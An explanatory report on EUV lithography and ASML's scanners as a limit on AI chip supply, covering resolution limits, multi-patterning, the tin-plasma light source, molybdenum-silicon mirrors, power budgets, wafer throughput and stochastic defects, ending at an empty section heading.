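# EUV lithography and High-NA scanners as limits on the supply of AI chips

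## What does lithography do, and why do AI chips need it?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), close to that of X-rays. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The printing machines are called scanners, and the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV scanner on the market. ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

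Because so many chips depend on so few machines, some forecasters of AI progress now track the supply of scanners. In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that by 2028 or 2029 ASML's output will be the tightest constraint on new AI computing power. He assumes that even with an aggressive expansion, ASML would make only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade. Whether he is right depends partly on what a scanner does to a wafer and how often a chip needs it.

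### From bare wafer to finished layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. The lowest layers form the transistors, the switches that do the computing. The layers above them are metal wiring, connected by vertical plugs. Nearly every layer goes through the same cycle, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023).

First a machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, and another coats the film with light-sensitive resist. The wafer then enters the scanner, where light picks up the pattern of a mask, the master copy for that one layer, and optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. The light changes the chemistry of the resist wherever it lands. In a positive resist, the more common type, the exposed areas become soluble, while in a negative resist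 they harden. A developer washes the soluble parts away and leaves a stencil. A gas or a chemical bath then etches the film through the openings in the stencil, or a beam of ions passes through them and alters how well the silicon conducts. The factory strips off the remaining resist, and the cycle repeats. For wiring, the factory partly reverses the order, etching trenches in an insulator and then depositing metal to fill them.

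Deposition and etching act on the whole wafer at once, so only the exposure determines where anything goes. This is why lithography accounts for so much of a chip's cost even though it adds no material. Patel puts its share at about 30% for advanced logic, which means processors as opposed to memory. Each new pattern must also line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres, an accuracy engineers call overlay, because a plug that misses its wire leaves the circuit broken.

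ASML's *How microchips are made* says modern chips have up to 100 layers. Patel estimates that a wafer made with a "3 nm" process has about 70 lithography layers, of which about 20 use EUV. That is one analyst's spoken estimate, and Tom's Hardware says more loosely that EUV is used for a handful of critical layers at 3 nm. By either account, chipmakers print most layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older technology, whose most advanced form uses 193 nm light. DUV scanners are cheaper and faster, so chipmakers reserve EUV for patterns that DUV cannot print well. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, which can take more than three months, before a saw cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon.

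### How fine a pattern light can print

The layers that go to EUV are those with the most tightly packed lines. Engineers measure the packing by pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. Half of that distance, the half-pitch, is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

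smallest half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

ASML writes the left-hand side as CD, for critical dimension. λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the space between the optics and the wafer. In air or a vacuum, NA cannot exceed 1. The best DUV scanners exceed 1 by filling the space with water, a technique called immersion lithography. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the shape of the illumination, the mask design and the resist quality.

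Chipmakers can find ways to lower k1, but only to 0.25. A mask with evenly spaced lines acts as a diffraction grating, splitting the light into beams that spread further apart as the lines get closer together. To form an image of the lines, at least two neighbouring beams must reach the wafer and interfere there. Measured on the same scale as NA, neighbouring beams are λ / pitch apart and the opening of the optics is 2 × NA wide. At the finest pitch that still prints, one beam passes through each edge of the opening, so λ / pitch = 2 × NA. The pitch is then λ / (2 × NA), and the half-pitch is 0.25 × λ / NA. At any finer pitch, one of the two beams misses the optics, and the wafer receives uniform light instead of lines.

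The formula applies to three classes of advanced scanner that ASML sells: immersion DUV, older EUV machines with an NA of 0.33 (low-NA), and newer EUV machines with an NA of 0.55 (High-NA). The stated resolutions in the table come from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page for immersion and from ASML's *EUV lithography systems* for both EUV classes. The remaining columns are calculated.

| Scanner | λ | NA | λ / NA | Floor at k1 = 0.25 | Stated resolution | Implied k1 |
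|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 40.9 nm | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 24.5 nm | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

Immersion DUV is near its resolution limit. Its k1 is close to the minimum, and ASML describes its NA of 1.35 as the highest in the industry. According to *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024), little room remains to adjust either wavelength or aperture in DUV. The move to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14 but improved resolution only about threefold, because EUV optics gather a much narrower cone of light. Glass and air absorb EUV, so the scanner has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum, and wide-angle mirrors are hard to build.

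Both EUV classes sit further above their floor. Software can use some of that slack. According to Tom's Hardware, existing 0.33 NA optics print finer features when software reshapes the mask pattern to correct in advance for optical distortion. The resist also imposes a limit. *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024) gives a target half-pitch of 8 nm for High-NA and reports that the molecular clusters in one metal-based resist are 1.8 nm apart, which is coarse for a line 8 nm wide.

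### Printing one layer in several exposures

The formula limits how close together two lines can be in a single exposure. Chipmakers can still go back and print more lines in the gaps, a technique called multi-patterning. They have used it with DUV to get well below 38 nm.

A layer with lines at a pitch of 40 nm has a half-pitch of 20 nm, which is too small for an immersion scanner to print in a single exposure. The chipmaker can divide the lines between two masks, with the odd-numbered lines on one and the even-numbered lines on the other. The lines from each mask then have a pitch of 80 nm and a half-pitch of 40 nm, which the scanner can print. The factory exposes and etches the odd lines, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then exposes and etches the even lines between them. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres to one side, every other gap is too narrow.

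Another version avoids that error by replacing the second exposure with a film. The chipmaker prints widely spaced ridges, deposits a thin film over their sides and then removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two upright walls of film, and these walls, spaced at half the original pitch, serve as the stencil. Repeating the process reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original. Because the walls can only follow the outlines of the ridges, the chipmaker usually needs further exposures to cut the lines into a working circuit.

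Multi-patterning requires more masks and machine time, and creates more chances for error. Tom's Hardware reports that at the 7 nm generation, DUV multi-patterning takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV. The comparison presumably covers only the critical layers, since a whole chip takes dozens of steps with either method.

EUV has not made multi-patterning obsolete. Ru-Gun Liu of imec, a Belgian research institute, told Semiconductor Engineering in *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms* that the industry used multi-patterning with 193 nm light while waiting for EUV to mature, and that the same thing is happening again before High-NA. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023), from the engineers' association IEEE, concludes that chipmakers will choose single or multiple exposures for each layer according to yield and cost, and that double patterning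 with EUV is likely. This matters for chip supply because a layer that needs two EUV exposures occupies an EUV scanner twice.

### Node names and the size of a die

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, with a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The length no longer measures anything. Industry roadmap committees have tied node names to a half-pitch since 1992, as EDACafe (2020) recounts, but the names that companies use have become marketing terms. According to WikiChip, recent names refer only to a generation of chips made in a particular technology. As the table above shows, low-NA scanners print the critical layers of 3 nm chips, yet the closest lines they can print in one exposure are 26 nm apart. The newest names use ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A16 and A14 stand for "1.6 nm" and "1.4 nm". A node name still identifies a particular recipe,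 with its own number of EUV layers.

A scanner exposes a wafer one rectangle at a time. Each rectangle, called an exposure field, measures at most 26 × 33 mm. To print it, the scanner moves the mask and the wafer in opposite directions while a slit of light sweeps across the pattern. It then steps to the next position and repeats the process, dozens of times per wafer. The optics shrink the mask pattern fourfold, so the pattern on the mask measures up to 104 × 132 mm.

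The exposure field covers 858 mm², and no ordinary die can be larger. AI processors come close to this limit because a bigger die holds more arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100, which was widely used in the AI boom after 2022, measures 814 mm², about 95% of the maximum. High-NA scanners halve the field, which matters most for designs of this size.

### What goes into an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a package of several dies from different production lines. One or more logic dies at the centre do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) surround them. Each stack is a pile of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory that a laptop uses, wired vertically so that data can reach the processor quickly. Another piece, often a thin slab of silicon called an interposer, carries the dense wiring between logic and memory.

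Of these parts, logic dies use EUV the most. DRAM makers also use it in volume production, though IEEE notes that DRAM has coarser features than logic, so fewer of its layers need EUV. Packaging doesn't use EUV because its wiring is much coarser. The difficulty there is size. An interposer can be larger than an exposure field, so IEEE points to large-field optical tools and to machines that write patterns directly, without a mask. According to Patel, Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use 3 nm wafers, 5 nm wafers and DRAM wafers, all of which take up time on EUV scanners.

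Accelerators could in principle be made with older, coarser processes, but they would run large AI models less efficiently. Patel points out that a large model runs on many chips at once (160 in one deployment by the Chinese company DeepSeek), and that every transfer between chips takes time and power. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more inside a chip, but at only around one terabyte per second between chips. Finer transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to move between chips. They also use less energy to switch, which matters when electricity is scarce.

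The supply chain between EUV scanners and AI accelerators includes only a few companies. Nvidia designs the most widely used accelerators but owns no factory. Its logic dies are made by Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Intel in the United States and Samsung in South Korea both design and manufacture chips, and Samsung is also a large memory maker. South Korea's SK Hynix, which Patel calls the largest memory manufacturer, makes DRAM and HBM, as does Micron, the main American maker. All five manufacturers buy their EUV scanners from ASML. Patel describes Nvidia as now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so little phone and PC production is left to convert to AI chips, and further growth has to come from new capacity.

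### Fineness and volume

Lithography can limit how fine an AI chip's features are or how many wafers the industry can print. Fineness depends on wavelength, numerical aperture and k1, so buying more scanners of the same type doesn't improve it. Volume depends on the number of scanners in factories, their speed and reliability, and the number of EUV exposures each wafer needs. At Patel's figure of 20 EUV layers, with one exposure each, a thousand 3 nm wafers need 20,000 scanner passes, whether they carry AI chips or any other kind.

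With multi-patterning, a factory with low-NA scanners can print features smaller than 13 nm by exposing its densest layers twice, but the same machines then produce fewer wafers. If five of those 20 layers needed a second exposure, the thousand wafers would take 25,000 passes, and a factory running its scanners at full capacity would lose a fifth of its output.

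## How does an EUV scanner make and steer its light?

An EUV scanner has to print with light that almost every material absorbs. Light comes in packets called photons, which carry more energy at shorter wavelengths. At 193 nm, a photon has about 6.4 electronvolts (eV), too little to free an electron in the silica glass of a DUV lens, so the light passes through. At 13.5 nm, it has about 92 eV, enough to knock an electron out of any atom. The scanner therefore needs mirrors in a vacuum. The German company ZEISS makes the mirrors for ASML.

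Neither lamps nor lasers can supply EUV light directly, so ASML uses a laser to heat tin into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. Light from the plasma reflects off a collector mirror, a set of mirrors called the illuminator, the mask, and a second set of mirrors called the projection optics before reaching the wafer.

### Tin droplets and laser pulses

The tin enters the source as a jet of molten metal. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes how the jet breaks into tiny drops, about 100 of which merge in flight to form each droplet that the laser hits. The merged droplets are 20–30 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) across, less than half the width of a typical human hair, and fly at 60–120 metres per second. Their position varies by less than 2 µm. ASML's latest commercial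 sources use 60,000 droplets a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. These figures imply that a source running nonstop would use roughly 150 to 500 grams of tin a day.

The laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pre-pulse flattens the droplet into a pancake, then a much stronger main pulse turns the tin into plasma. Without the pre-pulse, much of the main pulse would miss the droplet, because the laser beam is far wider than the droplet even at its focus. Flattening also thins the tin, so the laser heats more of it at once. Fomenkov and colleagues report that in ASML's early development systems, about 1% of the laser energy became usable EUV light without a pre-pulse and about 2.5% with one. Later changes to the laser and the shape of the target raised this share, called the conversion efficiency, above 5%.

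Patel describes three pulses per droplet, which matches a 1,000 W source that ASML is still developing. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech, plans to increase speed*, that source shapes each droplet with two pulses before the main one, and no shipping machine includes it. heise online's *EUV Lithography* calculates that the source will need 300,000 laser pulses a second to hit 100,000 droplets a second.

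The main pulse comes from a carbon dioxide (CO2) laser, which chipmakers typically install on the floor below the scanner. Each approaching droplet triggers a weak pulse, and five amplifiers strengthen it more than 10,000-fold. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the amplifiers, puts their average output at more than 30 kilowatts, with peaks of several megawatts.

The laser's wavelength of 10.6 µm matters because a dense plasma absorbs much of the EUV light it emits. Laser light penetrates a plasma only up to a certain electron density, and that limit falls with the square of the wavelength. A CO2 laser therefore heats tin plasma at about a hundredth of the electron density that a 1.064 µm solid-state laser can reach. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (Hemminga, Versolato and Sheil, 2022) gives the plasma's optical depth, a measure of how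 strongly it absorbs EUV, as about 0.5 with the CO2 laser and 6 with the shorter wavelength. At these optical depths, about 61% of the EUV light crosses the plasma unabsorbed with the CO2 laser, compared with about 0.25% with the shorter wavelength.

A long wavelength also has a drawback, because the plasma reflects more of the laser light. Hemminga and colleagues found in simulations that the best compromise was about 4 µm. However, they simulated round droplets, and flattening the droplet first reduces the reflection of CO2 laser light, so the advantage of 4 µm may be smaller in a real source.

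### What the plasma emits

Tin is useful because its atoms emit light strongly around 13.5 nm under a range of conditions. Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, attribute the light to atoms that have lost 8 to 14 electrons.

Published temperatures for the plasma differ by more than a factor of two. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* gives about 220,000 °C, nearly 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface, while ASML's *The hottest thing about ASML machines* gives about 500,000 kelvin. Fomenkov and colleagues put it at several tens of electronvolts, or several hundred thousand kelvin (1 eV corresponds to about 11,600 kelvin). If anything, this favours the higher figure, but the plasma is hotter at its core than at its edges, so no single temperature describes all of it.

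Most of the energy the tin radiates is at the wrong wavelengths. In Hemminga and colleagues' 4 µm simulation, the tin radiated about 70% of the laser energy it absorbed, but only about 16% of that radiation fell in the narrow band that EUV mirrors reflect. Cooler tin around the core then absorbs some of the useful light. Long pulses made this worse in the simulations in *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021). Efficiency peaked at 4% with a 30-nanosecond pulse and fell to 3.67% at 240 nanoseconds because the longer pulse produced more cold plasma.

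Researchers are also considering replacing the CO2 laser with solid-state lasers, which convert electricity into light more efficiently. Polek and colleagues used two such lasers and a tin foil 1 µm thick. A weak pulse from behind blew a thin cloud of tin off the foil, and a stronger pulse heated the cloud. With the best timing, this produced 35% more usable EUV per unit of laser energy than heating the foil without the first pulse. They took only two measurements per data point, and their spectrometer could measure only relative efficiency. The result supports spreading out the tin before heating it, but it doesn't show that the method would beat ASML's droplets.

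### Collecting the light and keeping tin off the mirror

The plasma radiates in all directions, and a large bowl-shaped mirror, the collector, catches part of the light. The collector is a section of an ellipsoid, a surface with two focal points that reflects light from one to the other. The laser beam enters through a hole in the middle of the collector and turns the tin into plasma at the first focal point. The reflected light converges at the second, called the intermediate focus, where it passes through a small opening into the scanner.

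Feigl, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOF, describes an early collector mirror more than 660 mm across that weighed about 50 kg. It covered 44% of the directions in which the plasma radiates and reflected 57% to 65% of the EUV that struck it. Light hits the rim at a different angle from the centre, so the coating's thickness had to vary across the mirror, with an accuracy of better than 0.015 nm at every point, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

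Nothing solid can shield this mirror from the plasma, because a window would absorb the light. Fast tin ions can damage the coating, and tin that settles on the surface blocks reflection. ASML therefore keeps hydrogen flowing through the vessel at low pressure, so the vacuum is not complete. The gas slows the ions and carries away heat. The plasma also splits some hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which remove tin from the mirror by the reaction

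Sn + 4H → SnH4

The product, stannane, is a gas that pumps can remove, but they have to do it quickly because it can break down on a surface and leave the tin behind again. Hydrogen also absorbs some EUV, and Fomenkov and colleagues report that source designers typically accept a loss of up to 20–30%.

Collector protection has improved a great deal. In 2017 Fomenkov and colleagues reported a lifetime of more than 100 billion pulses, or about 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. A collector with that lifetime would last longer in a factory, where the source pauses between exposures. Sources now typically run for well over a year before the collector needs replacing, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

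### Mirrors of molybdenum and silicon

A single polished surface reflects hardly any of the EUV that strikes it head-on. ZEISS gets around this by coating its mirrors with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between the two materials reflects a little light, and the layers are just thick enough for these weak reflections to reinforce each other. Light that reflects from one molybdenum-silicon pair travels further than light from the pair above it, by twice the thickness of a pair. If that extra distance is exactly one wavelength, the crests of the two waves coincide. For light arriving head-on,

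2 × thickness of one pair = 13.5 nm

so each pair should be about 6.75 nm thick. The real figure is slightly larger, because the wavelength stretches a little inside the materials and most light arrives at an angle.

The layers also absorb light. Less light reaches each deeper pair, and more of what reflects there is absorbed on the way out, so beyond a certain depth extra pairs add almost nothing. In theory, a stack of these materials can reflect at most about 75% of the light. Polek and colleagues give 68–70% for the mirrors in use. The reflections reinforce each other only at wavelengths within about 1% of 13.5 nm, so the rest of the plasma's radiation is useless for printing.

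Patel, speaking from memory, names the two materials as molybdenum and ruthenium, but the second is silicon. EUV masks have a thin protective cap of ruthenium over the layers, which may explain the mix-up.

The mirrors must also have an almost perfect shape. A bump 1 nm high shortens the light's path by 2 nm, 1 nm on arrival and 1 nm on departure, which is about 15% of a wavelength. Waves from different parts of the mirror would then reach the wafer out of step and blur the image. *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) compares an EUV mirror with a household mirror, both enlarged to the size of Germany. The largest error on the EUV mirror would be 0.1 mm high, while the household mirror would have errors of 5 metres.

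Scaled back down to a mirror about a metre across, 0.1 mm becomes roughly 0.1 nm, or 100 picometres. Mirrors for High-NA scanners do reach that size, and Zaczek says in *The Smaller the BIGGER* that ZEISS makes them in series to better than 100 picometres. Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) give about 20 picometres for a High-NA mirror, but that is a root-mean-square figure, a kind of average over the surface. ZEISS grinds and polishes each mirror, measures it, and corrects the remaining errors with an ion beam, repeating the work until the surface is within specification.

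A low-NA scanner has four mirrors in its illuminator and six in its projection optics. Some of the illuminator's mirrors consist of many small facets that motors can tilt. The facets spread the light evenly over the slit and set the angles at which it strikes the mask, which is one way to lower k1. In the projection optics, sensors and motors control each mirror's tilt to better than a billionth of a radian. A tilt of a billionth of a radian turns the reflected beam by twice that angle, which moves it 2 nm sideways over one metre.

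### A mask that reflects

A DUV mask is a glass plate with an opaque pattern. Because glass absorbs EUV, an EUV mask has to be another mirror, with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers beneath the protective cap. The circuit pattern lies on top, in a film that absorbs the light and usually contains tantalum. Light strikes the mask about 6° from the perpendicular so that the reflected beam leaves along a different path from the incoming one. At that angle, the edges of the film cast small shadows, so mask designers have to adjust the pattern to compensate.

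Defects are harder to fix on an EUV mask than on a glass mask. A speck or pit beneath the reflective layers bends all of them, and mask makers cannot reach it without destroying the mirror. They usually map such flaws before adding the pattern, then shift the pattern so that the absorbing film covers them.

Any defect that remains on the mask prints in the same place in every exposure field. If the mask holds dozens of small dies, the defect might ruin one die per field. But only one large AI processor such as the H100 fits in a field, so a fatal defect would ruin every die on the wafer.

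Dust can also land on a mask during use. A pellicle, a thin membrane a few millimetres above the pattern, catches particles where they are too far out of focus to print. Pellicles are routine in DUV. An EUV pellicle has to be only tens of nanometres thick to let enough light through, because the light crosses it twice, before and after it reflects off the mask. A membrane that passes 90% of the light in one crossing passes 81% in two. The pellicle also has to survive the heat from the light it absorbs, with very little gas to cool it. A chipmaker that leaves the pellicle off gets more light to the wafer but has to inspect its masks for particles more often.

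### Moving the mask and the wafer

During a scan, the mask moves in the opposite direction to the wafer and four times as fast, because the optics shrink the pattern fourfold. Patel recalls an acceleration of nine times gravity for both, but the mask probably accelerates faster than the wafer, since it has to reach four times the speed in about the same time. Electrostatic clamps hold the mask and the wafer in place because suction doesn't work in a vacuum.

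On their own, the best EUV scanners can place one layer over another to within about a nanometre. Patel gives around 3 nm for the total overlay error between layers. The total can be larger because a wafer goes through dozens of other steps between two EUV exposures, and heating, etching and new films can all distort it slightly. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so nine errors of 1 nm each would produce a total of 3 nm. To keep the total that low, most individual movements have to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

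The EUV light adds to the problem by heating the optics. ASML's most powerful industrial source delivers 600 W, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. A mirror that reflects 70% of the light absorbs the other 30%, so the first mirror after the intermediate focus would absorb about 180 W. Mirrors and masks change shape as they warm, and the scanner must correct for this while it prints.

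### From a megawatt of electricity to a watt of light

The light reflects eleven times between the intermediate focus and the wafer: four times in the illuminator, once at the mask and six times in the projection optics. If each reflection returns 70%, the share that arrives is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Small differences add up over so many mirrors. At 68% per reflection, only 1.4% of the light would arrive. Removing a single mirror increases the light at the wafer by 43%, a gain ZEISS has pursued in High-NA scanners by using three mirrors in the illuminator instead of four.

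Fomenkov and colleagues calculate that a scanner exposing 100 wafers an hour needs 200 W at the intermediate focus to deliver about 0.55 W to the wafer, which is less than 0.3%. They also calculate that ten reflections at 67% would leave about 2% of the light, but that estimate is too high, partly because 67% is a peak value for the ideal wavelength and angle, while real light has a spread of both. Losses in shaping the illumination, in the remaining gas and in the pellicle presumably account for much of the rest of the difference.

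The scanner uses a lot of electricity to produce this light. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* estimates up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) per machine each year, an average draw of 1.16 megawatts. An immersion DUV scanner draws about a tenth as much. Flaherty's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography* gives a figure of up to 1.4 megawatts for High-NA machines.

The table shows the power at each stage of a machine with a 200 W source. The electricity estimate is more recent than the other figures, so the overall ratio is only a rough guide.

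| Point in the machine | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | 1,160 kW | TechInsights' annual estimate, averaged |
| Laser light | 20 kW | Minimum given by Fomenkov and colleagues |
| Usable EUV from the plasma | 1 kW | 5% conversion efficiency |
| EUV at the intermediate focus | 200 W | Fomenkov and colleagues |
| EUV after eleven ideal reflections | 4 W | 70% per reflection |
| EUV needed at the wafer | 0.55 W | Fomenkov and colleagues, for 100 wafers an hour |

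About one part in two million of the scanner's electricity reaches the wafer as useful light. With the same losses after the intermediate focus, a 600 W source would deliver about 1.7 W to the wafer, or roughly one part in a million of the 1.4 megawatts that a High-NA machine can draw. Most of the energy turns into heat before it reaches the tin. The 30 kilowatts that TRUMPF gives for its laser amplifiers is less than 3% of what the scanner consumes.

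Across the industry, the total is still modest. EUV machines use about 11% of the electricity in chip factories that have them, according to TechInsights, which estimates that leading-edge factories could use more than 54,000 GWh a year by 2030. Flaherty assigns all 54,000 GWh to the EUV machines, which must be a mistake, because he also reports a separate figure of 6,100 for them. He gives the unit as gigawatts per year, but 6,100 GWh would match TechInsights' 11% share. That averages 0.7 gigawatts, so all the EUV scanners in the world would draw less power in 2030 than a single one-gigawatt AI data centre.

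## What decides how many wafers an EUV scanner can expose?

Resist records a pattern only after receiving a certain amount of light energy, called the dose and measured in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). Because only a watt or two of EUV reaches the wafer, delivering the dose takes up a large part of the wafer's time in the scanner. Moving the wafer and the mask takes up most of the rest.

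### Exposure time and overhead

The time per wafer is

time per wafer = (dose × exposed area / power at the wafer) + overhead

ASML rates its scanners' throughput on a wafer covered with 96 full exposure fields of 8.58 cm² each, or 824 cm². That exceeds the wafer's own area of 707 cm² because the outermost fields hang over the edge. Overhead, the time not spent exposing, includes reversing the stages between fields, aligning the wafer and exchanging it. The scanner has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another, and some of this work adds no time per wafer.

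Comparing a scanner model's throughput at two doses separates exposure time from overhead. ASML ran the NXE:3400C, a low-NA scanner from 2019, at 170 wafers an hour in its own factory with a dose of 20 mJ/cm². *EUV Industrialization* (ASML engineers Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists the same model at 135 wafers an hour with 30 mJ/cm². Each wafer therefore takes 21.2 seconds at the lower dose and 26.7 seconds at the higher one, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds. Since exposure time is proportional to dose, exposure at 30 mJ/cm² takes 16.5 seconds, which leaves 10.2 seconds of overhead. These figures imply that about 1.5 W of light reaches the wafer.

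The two figures date from different years and may not describe exactly the same configuration, so the split is approximate. It can be checked against the older NXE:3400B, for which ASML reported 140 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm² with a 246 W source. If that scanner's overhead was also 10.2 seconds, about 1.1 W reached the wafer, or 0.4% of the source power. Fomenkov and colleagues calculated a slightly lower share, under 0.3%, in 2017.

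The table applies the model to the 3400C at four doses, first with its original light source and then with one twice as powerful.

| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Exposure time | Wafers per hour | Wafers per hour, power doubled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 s | 170 | 230 | 35% |
| 30 | 16.5 s | 135 | 195 | 45% |
| 60 | 32.9 s | 83 | 135 | 62% |
| 90 | 49.4 s | 60 | 103 | 71% |

Doubling the source's power halves the exposure time but not the rest of the time spent on each wafer, so output less than doubles. Even with unlimited light, the 3400C could expose only about 350 wafers an hour. A brighter source helps most at high doses, where exposure takes up most of the time spent on each wafer.

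The table overstates the gain from a brighter source, because a scanner can use extra light only by moving faster. At 30 mJ/cm², each 33 mm field takes 0.17 seconds, so the wafer moves at roughly 0.2 metres per second and the mask at 0.8. To use twice the power, the stages must move twice as fast, and they take longer to reach that speed unless they also accelerate harder. ASML therefore redesigned the mechanics along with the source for the NXE:3800E, its current low-NA model. Maas and colleagues list faster-accelerating stages and a faster wafer handler among the changes. At its original rating of 220 wafers an hour, the 3800E finishes a wafer in 16.4 seconds, about as long as the 3400C needs for the exposure alone.

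### Why small features need more light

Chipmakers can't simply choose a low dose, because at 13.5 nm a given amount of energy consists of few photons. Each photon carries 92 eV, or 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so a dose of 30 mJ/cm², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per square nanometre, delivers about 20 photons per nm². The same dose of 193 nm light would contain about 14 times as many.

Photons arrive at random. If each spot receives N photons on average, the number varies from spot to spot with a standard deviation of √N, so the relative variation is 1/√N. Engineers call this variation shot noise.

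A round contact hole 20 nm across, which will later hold a vertical plug between layers, has an area of 314 nm². At a dose of 30 mJ/cm², about 6,400 photons land on it. Much of the light passes through the thin resist. If the resist absorbs 20% (an assumed figure, since absorption depends on the material and the thickness), it absorbs about 1,280 photons on average, with a standard deviation of 36, or 2.8%.

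A variation of 2.8% matters because a chip contains billions of contacts. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) says that large-scale production of logic requires a contact failure rate below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or three in a hundred billion. If the variation follows a bell curve, events that rare lie about 6.5 standard deviations from the average, so a 20 nm hole would have to open properly even with 18% less light than intended. Even at the permitted failure rate, a big die with ten billion contacts in one layer would average 0.3 failures in that layer. About a quarter of such dies would have at least one failed contact, and the designer would need to include spare circuits to save them.

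Smaller holes collect fewer photons. To keep the variation at 2.8%, the dose has to rise with the inverse square of the diameter.

| Hole diameter | Photons absorbed at 30 mJ/cm² | Variation | Dose that restores 2.8% | 3400C wafers per hour at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 1,280 | 2.8% | 30 mJ/cm² | 135 |
| 16 nm | 820 | 3.5% | 47 mJ/cm² | 100 |
| 12 nm | 460 | 4.7% | 83 mJ/cm² | 64 |
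| 10 nm | 320 | 5.6% | 120 mJ/cm² | 47 |

Real doses do not follow this rule exactly. A chipmaker can lower the dose by changing the resist, sharpening the image or accepting more variation. The table also holds resist thickness constant, but finer patterns need a thinner film because tall, narrow lines fall over. A thinner film absorbs less of the light, which raises the dose needed.

Shot noise is only one source of randomness. Each absorbed photon releases electrons, which scatter through the film before they trigger any chemistry, and the reactive molecules are unevenly spread to begin with. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) explains that this unevenness combines with shot noise during an EUV exposure. Line edges come out rough, and occasionally a feature fails to appear. imec's *EUV lithography sailing along the stochastic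 cliffs* lists these failures, called stochastic defects, as tiny bridges between lines, broken lines, and missing or merged contacts. Unlike mask defects, they appear in a different place each time, so correcting one spot on the mask won't remove them.

### How much random defects cost

Random (stochastic) defects keep factories from using the full resolution of their scanners. SemiWiki reports that EUV could in theory resolve a half-pitch below 12 nm, but these defects limit volume production to about 16–18 nm. Another SemiWiki article traces this gap to an imec yield model that now includes stochastic effects, so the range is partly a projection. The gap can increase demand for scanners, because a chipmaker may split a layer with a 14 nm half-pitch into two exposures to avoid random failures, even though the layer is within the optical limit of a low-NA machine.

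Factories can also reduce defects by raising the dose, but they then have to slow their scanners down or buy another one, says Chris Mack, the chief technology officer of Fractilia, in Semiconductor Digest's *New Stochastics Solutions from Fractilia Enables Semiconductor EUV Fabs to Control Yield*. According to the same article, stochastic effects can account for more than half of the patterning error an EUV process allows. Fractilia calls them the largest barrier to expected yields at advanced nodes. The company sells tools for measuring these effects, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the trade-off Mack describes follows from the photon count.

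Few defect rates are published because chipmakers guard their yields. *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process*, by Chen, a long-standing critic of EUV, discusses rates of around one in a million for the holes that connect wiring layers. That is more than 30,000 times the limit for large-scale logic, and no factory could sell chips with that many defects. The figure presumably describes test patterns or settings near the edge of what the process tolerates, where defects are common enough to count.

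Chipmakers can close some of the gap without extra light. Siemens' *Compact modeling of stochastics and application in OPC* describes software that reshapes the mask pattern to make random failures less likely. In a memory cell, it lowered the onset of defects more than tenfold compared with ordinary mask correction. In 2025, imec presented wafer results that agreed with the earlier simulations. Such gains let a chipmaker use a lower dose than photon calculations alone would suggest.

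### Two kinds of resist

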